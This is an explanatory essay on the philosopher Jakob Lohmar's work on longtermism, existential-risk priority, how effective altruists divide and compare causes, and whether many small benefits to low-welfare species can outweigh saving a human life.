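# Jakob Lohmar on existential risk and the ranking of moral causes

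## What has Lohmar written, and what is the case for putting existential risk first?

Jakob Lohmar is a moral philosopher at the University of Oxford. He works on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and on how to weigh benefits to some individuals against benefits to others. Both subjects bear on a dispute among philosophers and donors about whether reducing existential risk should come before other causes, such as global poverty or the treatment of animals. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nuclear war, extreme climate change and advanced AI are common examples.

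Much of the dispute has taken place within effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its main academic centre at Oxford was the Global Priorities Institute, where philosophers, economists and psychologists worked on the same questions from 2018 to 2025, according to the institute's *History of GPI*. The philosopher Hilary Greaves was its founding director, according to her IAI speaker profile, *Hilary Greaves*. Lohmar went to Oxford to write his doctorate under her.

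### Career and writings

Lohmar writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, that he studied philosophy and some economics in Germany and helped organise a local effective altruism group in Bonn. He also worked as a research assistant and taught seminars on moral uncertainty and the epistemology of disagreement (roughly, what you should believe when people as well informed as you disagree with you).

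His doctoral project had funding from within the movement. The EA Infrastructure Fund's payout report *May 2021* (2021) lists a grant of $88,557 for a thesis on longtermism, along with two questions he planned to examine. One was whether any moral reasons are strong enough to outweigh the enormous difference that our actions might make to the long-run future. The other was whether to reduce existential risk or bring about other "trajectory changes", meaning lasting changes in how well the future goes. The fund's managers expected most of the benefit to come from Lohmar's growth as a researcher rather than from the thesis itself.

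Lohmar summarised his thesis project in *Longtermism about the Moral Goodness of Acts* (2022), written for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German foundation that had given him a scholarship. He makes a case for longtermism and then challenges it with non-consequentialist reasons, which are moral reasons that do not come from the goodness of outcomes. For instance, we may have special obligations to people alive now and to the next generation because of our personal relations to them. If so, he writes, it might be morally best to work on extreme poverty even where work on the far future would do more good, though the summary does not settle whether it is.

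His published work since then is about animals. Lohmar's essay *The Moral Importance of Low Welfare Species* (2024) won the graduate category of the Oxford Uehiro Prize in Practical Ethics, and he developed it into a paper for the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species* (2025). In both, he asks whether benefits to creatures with a very small capacity for welfare could, in large enough numbers, outweigh saving a human life, and he concludes that in principle they could. Neither is about existential risk, but the usual case for reducing it also weighs a very large number of small things (in that case, small chances) against a large benefit to someone here and now.

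The rest of Lohmar's writing is informal and includes comments on other people's forum posts about longtermism, careers in AI, and how to divide the world's problems into causes. In one exchange he defends a volume of essays on longtermism against the complaint that it offers few new insights. He replies that testing ideas is also work, but academia rewards it badly, since in philosophy "mediocre new ideas are more publishable than good objections". He set out to do this kind of testing in his thesis.

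Lohmar's current academic position is unclear. The 2025 paper gives Oxford as his affiliation, and his undated forum profile still calls him a doctoral student working on his dissertation. Neither the finished thesis nor any paper after 2025 appears to be public. He does not rank reducing existential risk against other causes in any of the writings above.

### Longtermism and what it claims

Some versions of longtermism are stronger than others. The publisher's description of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an Oxford University Press collection, calls influencing the long-term future "one of the key moral priorities of our time", which allows for other priorities. The announcement for the Global Priorities Institute's *12th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2023) gives a stronger but conditional version, that agents who aim to do the most good should focus on the very long run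 rather than on more immediate concerns. Someone who also has other aims, such as keeping promises or looking after a family, could accept this and change little about how they live.

Greaves and her fellow philosopher William MacAskill mark the difference with two terms. Axiological longtermism is a claim about value, namely that in a wide range of decisions, the best options are those with the best prospects for the far future. Deontic longtermism adds that we ought to choose them. The second claim doesn't automatically follow from the first, because most people think there are things we may refuse to do, or must not do, even for a better outcome.

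Lohmar's thesis is about which acts are *morally best*, a question that falls between the two. An act can be morally best without being a duty, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. It can also produce the best outcome without being morally best, if it neglects a special obligation. This topic fits a complaint Lohmar makes on the forum. He says moral philosophers separate the axiological from the deontic and then read "deontic" so narrowly that it covers only obligations. People who reject consequentialism can then dismiss a consideration because it doesn't oblige them to do anything, without asking whether it gives them a good reason to act.

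The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people is worth five lives. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is true, as opposed to uncertainty about facts, such as whether a drug works. A doctor could know exactly what a drug will do and still be unsure whether relieving many mild pains matters more than curing one grave illness. Lohmar planned to ask whether doing what is best for the far future is still morally best once we take moral uncertainty into account.

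### The standard argument

Lohmar's summary for the Heinrich Böll Foundation follows the usual case for priority, and he says himself that it is in line with the existing literature. Spelled out, the case looks like this:

1. The future may hold vastly more people than are alive today.
2. Their welfare counts as much as ours.
3. We can lower the risk of an existential catastrophe, if only slightly.
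4. We should prefer the option with the higher expected value.
5. So reducing existential risk comes before causes that help only people in the present or near future.

The first two premises are familiar from the literature. According to one abstract listed on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their work, the expected future population is enormous "even on conservative estimates" and the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. Premise 3 explains why existential risk in particular ranks first. Most of what anyone does today has effects that fade or that nobody can foresee, whereas extinction is permanent. Lohmar writes in his Heinrich Böll Foundation summary that after such a catastrophe, no later generation would get the chance of a good life.

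As stated, though, premise 3 is too weak to support the conclusion. The argument requires that, for a given amount of money or effort, we can lower the risk by enough that the reduction multiplied by the size of the future exceeds the most good we could do for people now. It also assumes that future lives will on the whole be worth living. Premise 4 is disputed too. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran accepts that longtermists can point to an astronomical amount of expected good, but argues that their view conflicts with plausible doubts about adding up benefits across people.

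In reply to a post about longtermist institutions, Lohmar points out that even the strong longtermism of Greaves and MacAskill is a claim about the margin, about where the *next* unit of resources does most good. It does not require a society to spend even half its resources on the long-term future. He offers 10 percent of public resources as an illustration, with ordinary democratic procedures deciding on the rest. If "comes before" is read this way, the conclusion is much less alarming than it first sounds. However, a donor with a single grant to make is always deciding at the margin, so the argument applies fully to that donor.

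### An invented grant

Suppose a foundation can fund one of two grants, with numbers made up for illustration. A medical grant would save 1,000 lives now, for certain. A risk grant would lower the chance of human extinction by one in 100 million. Suppose too that if humanity avoids extinction, 100 trillion (10^14) people will live in the future, all with lives worth living.

The expected benefit of the risk grant is 10^14 × 10^-8 = 10^6, or a million lives, which is a thousand times what the medical grant achieves. This million is an average that includes the one case in 100 million in which the risk grant saves everybody. In every other case, the grant makes no difference to whether humanity survives, and the foundation will have let 1,000 people die for nothing.

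If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, the same risk grant saves an expected 8 × 10^9 × 10^-8 = 80 lives, and the medical grant saves more than twelve times as many. The probability and the cost are the same in both calculations, and only the group of people counted has changed.

The two grants tie when the future holds 10^11 people, about twelve times the present population. Given the assumed effect on the risk, a future of a few thousand years at something like today's birth rate would therefore be enough for the argument, without a galactic civilisation. With the assumed 10^14 people, the risk grant stays ahead until it lowers the chance of extinction by only one in 100 billion. It would be hard to say what evidence could distinguish a grant with so small an effect from one with none.

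Much larger futures appear in the literature. In a critical essay, the research centre global dis:connect quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who values a reduction in existential risk of a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion human lives. In powers of ten, a change of 10^-20 in the probability is worth 10^20 lives, which corresponds to a future of about 10^40 people. If premise 1 uses a number that large, almost any reduction in the risk will outweigh any medical grant, and the quality of the evidence for the reduction hardly seems to matter. Some readers take this as proof of how important the future is, and others as a sign that something has gone wrong with the method.

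### How to count people who do not exist yet

Instead of counting future people fully or not at all, a foundation could give them less weight than people alive today. Suppose it values a life 1 percent less for each year further in the future, and suppose the 10^14 future people arrive evenly over a million years, 100 million a year. Even this small annual discount reduces their total value by 99.99 percent, to the equivalent of about 10^10 present lives, and the risk grant is then worth 100 of those. Adding the 80 expected lives among people alive today brings the grant's value to 180 lives, still far less than the medical grant's.

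It has also made a person born a thousand years from now worth about one 21,000th of a person born today, which is very hard to defend. Discounting for uncertainty is reasonable, since humanity may not last that long or the grant's effect may wear off, but that uncertainty belongs in the probabilities and doesn't show that a later life matters less.

A different doubt about premise 2 is harder to dismiss. If extinction happens, nearly everyone in the million will never exist, and so will have lost nothing. Many people therefore think that we have strong reasons to make people happy but little or no reason to create additional happy people. On that view, the foundation should use the figure of 80, and it can do so without being biased against later dates.

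Lohmar grants that this view is common sense but finds the intuition behind it fragile. He imagines a choice between doubling a happy person's happiness and using the same resources to create another person who is as happy as the first is now. Suppose you create the new person, who has a good life and is grateful for it. Lohmar says that, intuitively, it would not have been better to make the first person happier instead.

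The example does weaken the intuition, but the person who misses out in it is already happy and forgoes only a luxury. In the grant case 1,000 people die, and someone who agrees with Lohmar about the example may still refuse to let existing people die so that others can come into existence. The example supports giving *some* weight to creating good lives. It doesn't establish how much, but with 10^14 people to come, the risk grant comes out ahead even if each of them has only a thousandth of the weight of a person alive now.

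Those who give no weight to creating people can still care about the far future. They might fund a trajectory change, which leaves the odds of survival as they are but makes life better for whoever comes later. This is one reason longtermists face a real choice between reducing existential risk and pursuing trajectory changes, a choice Lohmar had put on his list in 2021. However, large interventions tend to change who is born, so that better-off people take the place of worse-off people and no particular person gains. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. Lohmar raises it in a footnote about farm animals and remarks that it applies equally to humans when we mitigate climate change. He thinks we should not overstate the moral difference it makes. It is a larger obstacle for anyone who insists that a benefit must go to somebody who would have existed anyway, and who will therefore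 have trouble justifying most trajectory changes as well as the risk grant.

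## How does Lohmar think causes should be divided and compared?

The foundation in the invented example had to choose between two grants. Donors and charities often start by choosing a cause, meaning a broad problem area such as global health or AI safety, and then look for good projects within it. The claim that existential risk comes first is about causes, so it matters how causes are divided.

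Lohmar discussed how to divide and compare causes in two threads on the EA Forum. In one, he replied on 23 October 2025 to MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, posted on 10 October. The other is about *Doing Prioritization Better* (2025), a study by the Worldview Investigations Team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement. He seems to have joined that thread on 23 October or later, since his profile lists his comments there above the one on MacAskill's post.

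### How much research compares causes?

The team wanted to know what kind of prioritisation effective altruists do. It considered three causes: global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks, which include existential risks. It then estimated how much staff time ten organisations spent on each of three types of work.

| Type of work | What researchers rank | Full-time staff | Share |
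|---|---|---|---|
| Within-cause prioritisation | Projects inside one cause, such as bednets and malaria vaccines | 198.1 | 89.4% |
| Cause prioritisation | Whole causes, such as global health and existential risk | 19.5 | 8.8% |
| Cross-cause prioritisation | Projects from different causes, such as bednets and AI safety research | 3.95 | 1.8% |

The team took its numbers, which it calls rough, from staff lists, other public information and short conversations with some of the organisations. It concluded that the movement "may well be radically misallocating its prioritization efforts". Lohmar cites the figure in the middle row as 8 percent.

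### The objection

Lohmar objects that these categories depend on the list of causes. Animal welfare can be one cause, two (farmed animals and wild animals), or more if we also separate vertebrates from invertebrates. Research comparing farmed with wild animals is within-cause work if animal welfare is one cause, but cause prioritisation if it is two. If we put everything into a single cause, all prioritisation is within-cause by definition. If we keep dividing, the causes shrink until they look like what we normally call interventions, and Lohmar infers that there may be no fundamental difference between the two. He finds it unsurprising that most work falls inside a single cause when there are only three, and he asks whether a list of ten would change the result.

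Others on the forum had the same trouble. The person who asked *Why cause area as the unit of analysis* had tried to put a wiki's hundred or so cause areas in order and ended up "pretty confused about the nature of cause areas".

David Moss, listed by Rethink Priorities as its director of worldview investigations, answered for the team. He agreed that the distinction would collapse if causes were as small as "malaria nets in Uganda", but he doubted that a somewhat finer list would change much, since someone who compares plant-based meat with corporate campaigns still isn't comparing either with nuclear security. He added that researchers can do a cost-effectiveness analysis of a particular animal project but not of "animals" as a whole, so they have to judge broad areas by their general features.

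Lohmar's counterexample is the dispute over longtermism. Whether to focus on people in the far future or on people alive now is a standard question of cause prioritisation, yet both groups fall under "human welfare". If a shared heading made a comparison within-cause, this one would be within-cause too, and so would almost any other, since we can almost always find a shared heading. Moss called the longtermism case a great example and granted that there is a real tension. He said that "cause prioritisation" combines several features that usually occur together, and that when only some of them are present, there may be several equally reasonable ways to describe the work.

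Lohmar seems right about the labels, but Moss's point about method still holds, because changing the labels doesn't make a vague comparison of two huge areas more precise.

### Does the result survive?

Lohmar thinks the study's results are "probably rather robust", for two reasons. First, researchers already orient themselves by something like the team's three causes, so little work falls between those causes and specific projects in breadth. Second, the team seems to use its causes as examples of a certain breadth, without sticking strictly to the list, so the 8 percent could be read as the share of work on areas about as broad as global health. He would still like the study repeated with around 15 causes.

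The team's entries support the second reason. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, sometimes weighs AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk against each other, and the team counted this as cause prioritisation although all three are global catastrophic risks. About 12 people at the funder Open Philanthropy do what the team itself describes as cause prioritisation within global health or catastrophic risks, but the team counted them as within-cause.

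We can roughly apply Lohmar's test by moving those 12 into the middle row, along with about three full-time staff at 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Their work would have counted as cause prioritisation if 80,000 Hours had not decided to concentrate on AI. The share of cause prioritisation then rises from about 9 to about 16 percent, while within-cause work still takes up more than 80 percent. This rough check supports Lohmar's guess.

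The Global Priorities Institute, now closed, affects the result more than the choice of list does. It accounted for 15.8 of the 19.5 staff in the middle row, and without it, cause prioritisation falls below 2 percent of the remaining work.

### One project and a whole movement

Moss suggested that it may help to consider individual projects separately from the movement as a whole. A narrow project can contribute to a broad comparison, but if nobody looks beyond a single cause, the movement isn't comparing causes broadly. Lohmar agreed, and likened the movement to a company whose employees each do a narrow task but together make a complete product. He added that some people should still look across causes.

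He had made a similar argument about 80,000 Hours when it announced that it would focus on AI. At least one organisation should give career advice across causes, he wrote, and 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate because of its experience and reputation. He granted that the same staff could do good work on AI instead. He also liked the decision better once someone described it as the *outcome* of a comparison between causes, because an organisation that has compared all causes and found that the best careers are in AI is still neutral between causes in the sense he thinks important.

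### Joining partial rankings

Moss doubted that narrow comparisons would combine in the way the company analogy requires. If animal researchers compare farmed with wild animals, and researchers on catastrophic risks compare biosecurity with AI safety, neither group has shown how wild animals compare with biosecurity.

Lohmar replied that the comparisons should overlap. Each cause should appear in several partial rankings, meaning rankings that cover only some of the causes. His example, with "<" for "ranks below", goes like this:

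1. Present people < farmed animals.
2. Farmed animals < wild animals.
3. So present people < wild animals.

He uses these rankings to illustrate the inference and does not argue for them. The step to line 3 relies on transitivity: if A ranks below B and B ranks below C, then A ranks below C. This means nobody has to compare present people with wild animals directly, which could save a lot of work. Sixteen causes make 120 pairs, but 15 comparisons are enough to find the top cause, because a cause that loses one comparison can be ruled out.

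The two rankings can be combined because they share an item, farmed animals, that ranks above one of the other two causes and below the other. Sharing an item wouldn't be enough by itself. If farmed animals and biosecurity both ranked above present people, the rankings would share present people, but we wouldn't know which of the other two ranked higher.

"Ranks below" must also mean the same thing in both lines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $1 million buys 100 units of welfare for present people, 300 for farmed animals and only 60 for wild animals, because we know so little about how to help them. One team ranks by welfare per dollar and puts present people below farmed animals. Another ranks by the size of the problem and puts farmed animals below wild animals, which are far more numerous. Combining the two rankings puts present people below wild animals, even though each dollar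 buys more welfare for present people. Moss thinks mismatches like this are common. Some researchers never estimate cost-effectiveness, and those in global health tend to want solid evidence, while those in catastrophic risk accept speculative bets with a higher expected value.

Finally, the judgements have to be consistent. If a third team puts wild animals below present people, the three rankings form a circle, and transitivity would imply that present people rank below themselves. At least one ranking must then be wrong, but we can't tell which from the circle alone. Errors also build up along a chain. If we are 80 percent sure of each of two lines and the errors are independent, we should be 64 percent sure that both are right. With six such lines, the chance that all are right is about one in four.

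So overlap deals with Moss's worry that the rankings are disconnected, but does little about the differing standards. Researchers also still have to make the hardest comparison. As another commenter, Nick Laing, pointed out in the same thread, we can compare two chicken-welfare campaigns without knowing how much a chicken matters relative to a human, but we need to know this to compare either campaign with a programme for people. Line 1 of Lohmar's example requires this kind of judgement, though the chain lets researchers make it once and then reuse it.

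A chain of this kind also gives only the order of the causes, whereas the study uses "ranking" to mean positions on a scale. A donor who wants to split a budget needs to know how much better one cause is than another. If farmed animals were three times as good a use of money as present people, and wild animals twice as good as farmed animals, wild animals would be six times as good as present people, and the errors in the two estimates would multiply too.

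Rethink Priorities (2026) has since tried to compare the broad causes by a common standard. Its Cross-Cause Fund, launched in May 2026, divides donations using a model of moral weights, time discounting and other uncertainties. The fund keeps the coarse division, giving to the same three broad causes that the 2025 study used.

### MacAskill's list of AI causes

MacAskill wants effective altruists to help the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines roughly as AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a human expert, and more cheaply. He thinks the movement's usual list of five causes is too short for this, and offers an illustrative replacement with 16. The usual five are global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biorisk, and "meta", or work on the movement itself.

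Lohmar picks out seven of them:

- AI safety
- AI character, or how AI systems should behave and what dispositions they should have
- AI welfare and digital minds
- the economic and political rights of AIs
- AI-driven persuasion and the damage it does to public knowledge
- AI for better reasoning, decision-making and coordination
- coups that people carry out with the help of AI

He imagines someone comparing these seven for effectiveness. This is cause prioritisation on MacAskill's division, but within-cause work if "AI" is one cause. The research would be the same either way, but the division would affect which row it counted towards in a study like Rethink Priorities'.

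MacAskill warns against treating AI as a cause area at all. He sees it as a set of predictions about the world that affect most things people might care about, including how to help the global poor. The forum user zdgroff agrees that several of the AI problems deserve their own entries, but notes that the same is true of wild animals and invertebrates and that the list could keep growing. He would settle for four causes: poverty, animals, AI takeover and the governance of a world with AGI.

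The division can also affect which cause ranks first, though Lohmar doesn't draw this conclusion. Suppose $1 million does 100 units of good in AI safety, 10 in AI character, 10 in AI rights and 60 in biorisk. If we treat the three AI causes as one and take their average, AI scores 40 and ranks below biorisk. If we list them separately, AI safety ranks first. Ranking causes by their best project would avoid this reversal, but *Doing Prioritization Better* leaves open whether rankings of causes track the average project or the best ones.

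A similar point applies to MacAskill's case. He writes that the AGI-related causes other than biorisk and technical alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals we intend) are "in the aggregate" at least as important as those two. That could be true even if each of the other causes mattered much less than alignment, and a person choosing a career has to pick one. MacAskill's answer is that so few people work on the newer causes that one more is generally worth more there than in technical safety. Because this claim is about the value of one more person, it has to be checked for each cause separately.

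His list also doesn't separate work on survival from work on the quality of the future. AI safety work aims largely at preventing a catastrophe, while work on the rights of AIs is more about how good the future will be if we avoid one, which makes it closer to a trajectory change. So ranking "AI" first doesn't settle whether reducing existential risk comes first.

In his comment of 23 October, Lohmar wrote that if the number of promising causes is growing from about five to ten or 20, comparing them should be especially valuable. He thought MacAskill would agree, since the post is itself an exercise in cause prioritisation, but felt that it put more weight on investing in the new causes than on finding out which are most promising. He also thought that further research could probably still tell us a lot about how much good work on each of them would do.

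Lohmar and MacAskill don't seem far apart. Ten days earlier, MacAskill had told another commenter that some of his causes might turn out to be "damp squibs" and that research was needed to tell which. He also warned in the post that the new areas can't yet absorb many people, and he expects most interested people to do other work for now and switch later. That leaves some time for the comparisons Lohmar wants before many careers depend on them. MacAskill has since made one such judgement. According to the summary of a later interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he considers the character of AI models one of the most important and most neglected factors.

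## Can many small benefits outweigh saving one human life?

Lohmar ranked farmed animals above present people to show how partial rankings combine, but he left open how to weigh benefits to animals against benefits to people. In his 2025 paper on low-welfare species, he considers an extreme case, weighing benefits to creatures such as bees or shrimp against a single human life.

### Headaches and lives

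Suppose you can save either one person from death or a larger group from paralysis. Many people think you should prevent the paralysis if enough people face it. But if the larger group faces only mild headaches, many of the same people would save the one life, however large the group is.

In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) uses this pair of cases to distinguish the main views. On full aggregation, which he calls "pure", enough headaches or enough cases of paralysis outweigh a death. On limited aggregation, enough cases of paralysis outweigh a death, but no number of headaches does. One could also reject aggregation in both cases, but Lohmar points out that we should then save one life rather than prevent a billion cases of paralysis.

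Defenders of limited aggregation usually say that a headache isn't "relevant" to a death. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turns this idea into a rule. Each person has a claim to be helped, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they are. We ignore any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim competing with it, add up the rest, and help the side with the larger total.

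### What Lohmar asks

A species' welfare range is the distance between the worst and the best lifetime well-being that its members can realistically have. This excludes cases such as a mouse that a machine keeps in bliss for centuries. Lohmar calls a species low-welfare if its range is several orders of magnitude smaller than ours, for example less than 0.1 percent of it. He doesn't think anyone could measure these ranges exactly, and he assumes only that we can sometimes say one range is *at least* a certain number of times as large as another.

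Invertebrates are the most likely candidates, if they have any welfare, and Lohmar thinks many fish, reptiles, birds and small mammals plausibly qualify too. Their lives are short, their brains may allow only weaker pleasures and pains, and they can't have goods such as scientific understanding.

Lohmar's human case involves about the largest benefit there is, saving someone who has lived only a short time and would go on to have as long and good a life as a human can. The question is whether there is any benefit that we ought to give to some number of creatures rather than save this person. Full aggregation implies that there is. Lohmar takes that view seriously but argues on the assumption that it is false, so that his argument also addresses people who would never let someone die to prevent headaches, however many.

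The answer matters to donors, who can pay to protect people from tropical diseases or to improve the treatment of farmed salmon. But even if many small benefits can outweigh saving a life in principle, we still don't know how many salmon it would take. To use an invented figure, if a shrimp's welfare range is a millionth of ours, and all benefits that count are added at full value, then saving one person is worth about as much as saving a million shrimp, though Lohmar doesn't commit to any such number.

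### The argument for always saving the human

Lohmar first builds a case against the view he ends up defending:

1. No creature can gain more than the whole of its welfare range.
2. The range of a low-welfare species is tiny compared with ours.
3. So even the largest benefit to one of its members is tiny compared with saving a human life.
4. No number of benefits can outweigh a benefit to someone else compared with which each of them is tiny.
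5. So no number of benefits to members of low-welfare species can outweigh saving a human life.

The argument depends mainly on line 4, which he calls Irrelevance of Tiny Benefits. It naturally explains why curing many mild headaches can't outweigh saving a life. Giving extra weight to the badly off, as Voorhoeve does, doesn't necessarily make tiny benefits to animals count against a life. If that extra weight could make tiny benefits count, curing mild headaches could also outweigh saving a life, provided the people who had them were badly off enough.

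In the 2024 prize essay, Lohmar defined "minor benefits" as benefits that can't outweigh a human life, however many there are, and a low-welfare species as one whose whole welfare range is only as large as a minor benefit. This definition of a low-welfare species depends on the disputed idea, since if full aggregation is true, there are no minor benefits and so no low-welfare species. The 2025 definition goes by size alone, so both sides can use it to talk about the same animals.

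### A species far above ours

To test line 4, Lohmar imagines a species whose welfare range is vastly larger than ours. Suppose one member could gain a million times as much as any human can, but the same resources could instead give a billion humans the largest benefit a human can have. Helping the humans would do a thousand times as much good in total, but line 4 implies that we should help the one creature, because each human's benefit is tiny compared with the creature's. Lohmar finds this clearly wrong and rejects line 4.

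The example resembles Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gets more well-being out of every resource than all of us together. Some people would accept that such a monster should have everything, since that produces the most good. Lohmar's version, with its billion humans, closes off this answer, and the comparison with the monster is new in the 2025 paper. He also sees little self-interest behind our reaction, because as far as we know no such species exists. (A footnote allows that sentient AI might one day be one, but he doubts that this affects anyone's intuitions.)

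Someone could reply that benefits always count if they are above a certain absolute threshold, and that saving a human life is above it while anything we can do for a bee is below it. Lohmar calls this suspiciously convenient. Members of the higher species would presumably set the threshold above anything that can happen to us, and we have no good reason to think ours is the right one.

A less arbitrary line might separate different kinds of good. The philosopher Dale Dorsey holds that harms which wreck a person's major life projects are worse than any number of harms which don't. Bees presumably have no life projects, so a rule like Dorsey's could rank one human life above any number of bees' lives without ranking one life of the higher species above any number of ours. *Still Lives for Headaches* (Schönherr 2017), which Lohmar cites against such views, gives a counterexample. Bob wants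 to be a trombonist, but the noise will give him such bad headaches that he has to settle for the flute, his second choice. The only way to prevent this is to give everyone headaches that are almost bad enough to upset their own plans. Dorsey's view implies that we should give everyone these headaches so that Bob can play the trombone, which is hard to believe. Lohmar adds that the higher species might have a kind of good that ranks above all of ours, and we would hardly give it absolute priority for that reason.

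### Fairness and empathy

Refuting line 4 removes one argument for absolute human priority, but it doesn't show that animals can outweigh a human life. Lohmar offers two further arguments for that claim.

One argument is about fairness. Anyone with money to spare can nearly always save human lives by giving it to an effective charity. So if no number of bees could outweigh a human life, we should never spend money on bees, however cheaply we could help them. We probably shouldn't even take a minute to let a bee out of the room, since enough saved minutes could help a person. Lohmar regards this as an extreme form of discrimination, and compares it to saving one healthy person rather than any number of disabled people whose lives contain less welfare.

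The comparison is weaker than it looks, because saving a disabled person's life is normally a very large benefit. Someone who ignores only *tiny* benefits can therefore condemn that policy and still say that bees are different. But Lohmar's argument requires less than it did in 2024, when he said that fairness requires special consideration for animals with a low capacity for welfare. He now needs only the claim that it is unfair *never* to help a species, even when we could do its members an enormous total amount of good.

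Lohmar's other argument appeals to empathy. A bee's life is all it has, even if that life may look insignificant to us. Lohmar means that this attitude would be appropriate for a creature with that much to gain or lose, not that bees actually think this way. He finds it arrogant to treat the bee's greatest goods as irrelevant whenever ours are at stake.

This fits Voorhoeve's reason for ignoring headaches. As Schönherr explains it, a claim doesn't count if it would be wrong for the person who has it to put it first. You may let a stranger die to save your own arm, but not to get rid of a headache. A creature about to lose everything seems closer to the person who could lose an arm, and Lohmar remarked in 2024 that Voorhoeve's kind of theory might support his view if animals had claims too. Schönherr objects that what you may do for yourself doesn't settle what a third party should do. You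 could save your own arm and still agree that a doctor should save the stranger. Similarly, a donor could grant that a bee may put itself first and still choose the human.

### Absolute or relative size?

Both arguments suggest that we should look at how large a benefit is relative to how much good the creature can have. The 2024 essay ended with a test like this, but in the 2025 paper Lohmar finds a problem with using it alone. Suppose relieving a person's headache does exactly as much good as saving a bee's life. Relieving the headache provides a tiny part of the good a human can have, while saving the bee provides nearly all the good a bee can have, so by this test we should save one bee rather than spare all of humanity a headache.

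He therefore combines the two tests, so that a benefit counts if it is large enough compared with the competing benefit in either absolute *or* relative terms. The table shows whether, on each test, enough instances of one benefit could outweigh a single instance of another.

| Many of these | Against one of these | Absolute test | Relative test | Either test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human headaches relieved | Human life saved | No | No | No |
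| Human headaches relieved | Bee's life saved | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human lives saved | Life saved in the higher species | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bees' lives saved | Human life saved | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the combined test gives the answers Lohmar wants in all four rows. This supports it somewhat, although he designed it with these cases in mind and admits that it is less simple than either test alone.

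He also leaves open what a benefit's size should be measured against. The species' welfare range can't be the final answer, since someone with an incurable chronic illness may have a much smaller range than other humans, and we shouldn't dismiss a benefit to them because it is small by human standards. That leaves the individual's own range or their actual welfare. The choice matters for a person who could have a good life but has a very bad one. If we use actual welfare, relieving that person's headache might count against saving a life.

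Before Lohmar, Eggel and Martin applied limited aggregation to animals in *Limited aggregation for resolving human-wildlife conflicts*. They argue that the basic interests of many animals can outweigh the basic interests of a few humans, even if each animal matters less. They use a ratio of 1,000 to 1 to illustrate this when discussing whether to cull wildlife to stop a disease. They sort interests into basic and trivial ones and never add up trivial interests against basic ones, so no number of hunters' pleasures could justify killing a fox. Lohmar's combined test allows such a trade if each pleasure is large enough in absolute terms. Eggel and Martin leave open whether insects' interests are similar enough to ours to be added up against them, which is close to the question Lohmar tries to answer.

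The relative test has limits even where it helps. *Partial Aggregation's Utility Monster*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a being that lives for 100 trillion years and has slightly blurry vision for a few minutes each morning. The nuisance adds up to so much over that life that, on limited aggregation, a doctor should apparently cure it rather than spare any number of people days of torture. The two harms are much closer when each is measured relative to the welfare its victim can have, so the torture would probably count on Lohmar's test. But on the post's figures, it would still take about 100 torture victims to match the blurry vision. The problem arises from adding up welfare over whole lives, as Lohmar does. The post's author prefers to compare moments. On that approach, some species might no longer qualify as low-welfare, if their welfare ranges are small mainly because they die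 young.

Lohmar concludes that enough of these benefits can in principle outweigh a human life, but calls this conclusion "very preliminary" and says that neither fairness nor empathy provides a decisive argument. The 2024 essay did not include this caveat. The paper appears to have received no published academic reply. In a personal blog post of August 2025, Pratyush Chaudhuri calls the proposal "superficial" and says it contains nothing new, but admits that he has no answer either.

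### From one death to many headaches

Lohmar assumes that no number of headaches can outweigh a life. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues against this in small steps, an argument often called the spectrum objection. It holds that one death is less bad than some large number of mutilations, which are less bad than a larger number of slightly lesser injuries, and so on through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If each step holds and "less bad than" is transitive, one death is less bad than some number of headaches.

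Schönherr gives figures for part of such a chain. Ten people having a serious migraine six days a week is worse than one person having it every day, and 100 people having it five days a week is worse still. A death is first on his list, and a barely noticeable headache one day a week is 25th. If each step took ten times as many people, the chain would reach that headache with 10^24 people, far more than have ever lived. But under limited aggregation, no number of these headaches can outweigh a death.

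We could break the chain by denying one of its steps. Norcross thinks the step involving death is the best one to deny, but denying it implies that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every other sentient being in the universe. He also doubts that we believe a life outweighs any number of small benefits, since we sometimes favour higher speed limits that save many people a little time but lead to a few more deaths.

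The main reply is that limited aggregation, as Voorhoeve and others defend it, is a view about whom we ought to help, not about which outcome is better, and "ought to be chosen over" need not be transitive. In Tomlin's example, a prize can go to A, B or C. Other people would be happier if A got it than if B did, and happier if B got it than if C did. But C would be so miserable about losing to A that, between those two, C should get it. So even a utilitarian should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

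Lohmar needs this reply more than most, because his own verdicts form a loop. He holds that some number of bees' lives outweighs a human life and that some larger number of headaches outweighs those bees' lives, but that no number of headaches outweighs a human life. Norcross needs a long chain of comparisons to reach this kind of conflict. Lohmar's verdicts reach it in two steps, and he can't deny either step without giving up a row of the table. He can accept the loop because his question is about what we ought to do, though he doesn't discuss it.

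Accepting it has a drawback when all three options are available. Suppose a rescuer can save the human, save the bees or relieve the headaches. If we ignore every claim that is too weak compared with the human's, we ignore the headaches, and she should save the bees. But if she loses the option of saving the human, which she wasn't going to choose anyway, the headaches count again, and she should relieve them instead of saving the bees. Defenders of limited aggregation have answered objections of this kind by saying that the presence of a stronger claim changes what matters morally, and Tomlin finds their answers convincing.

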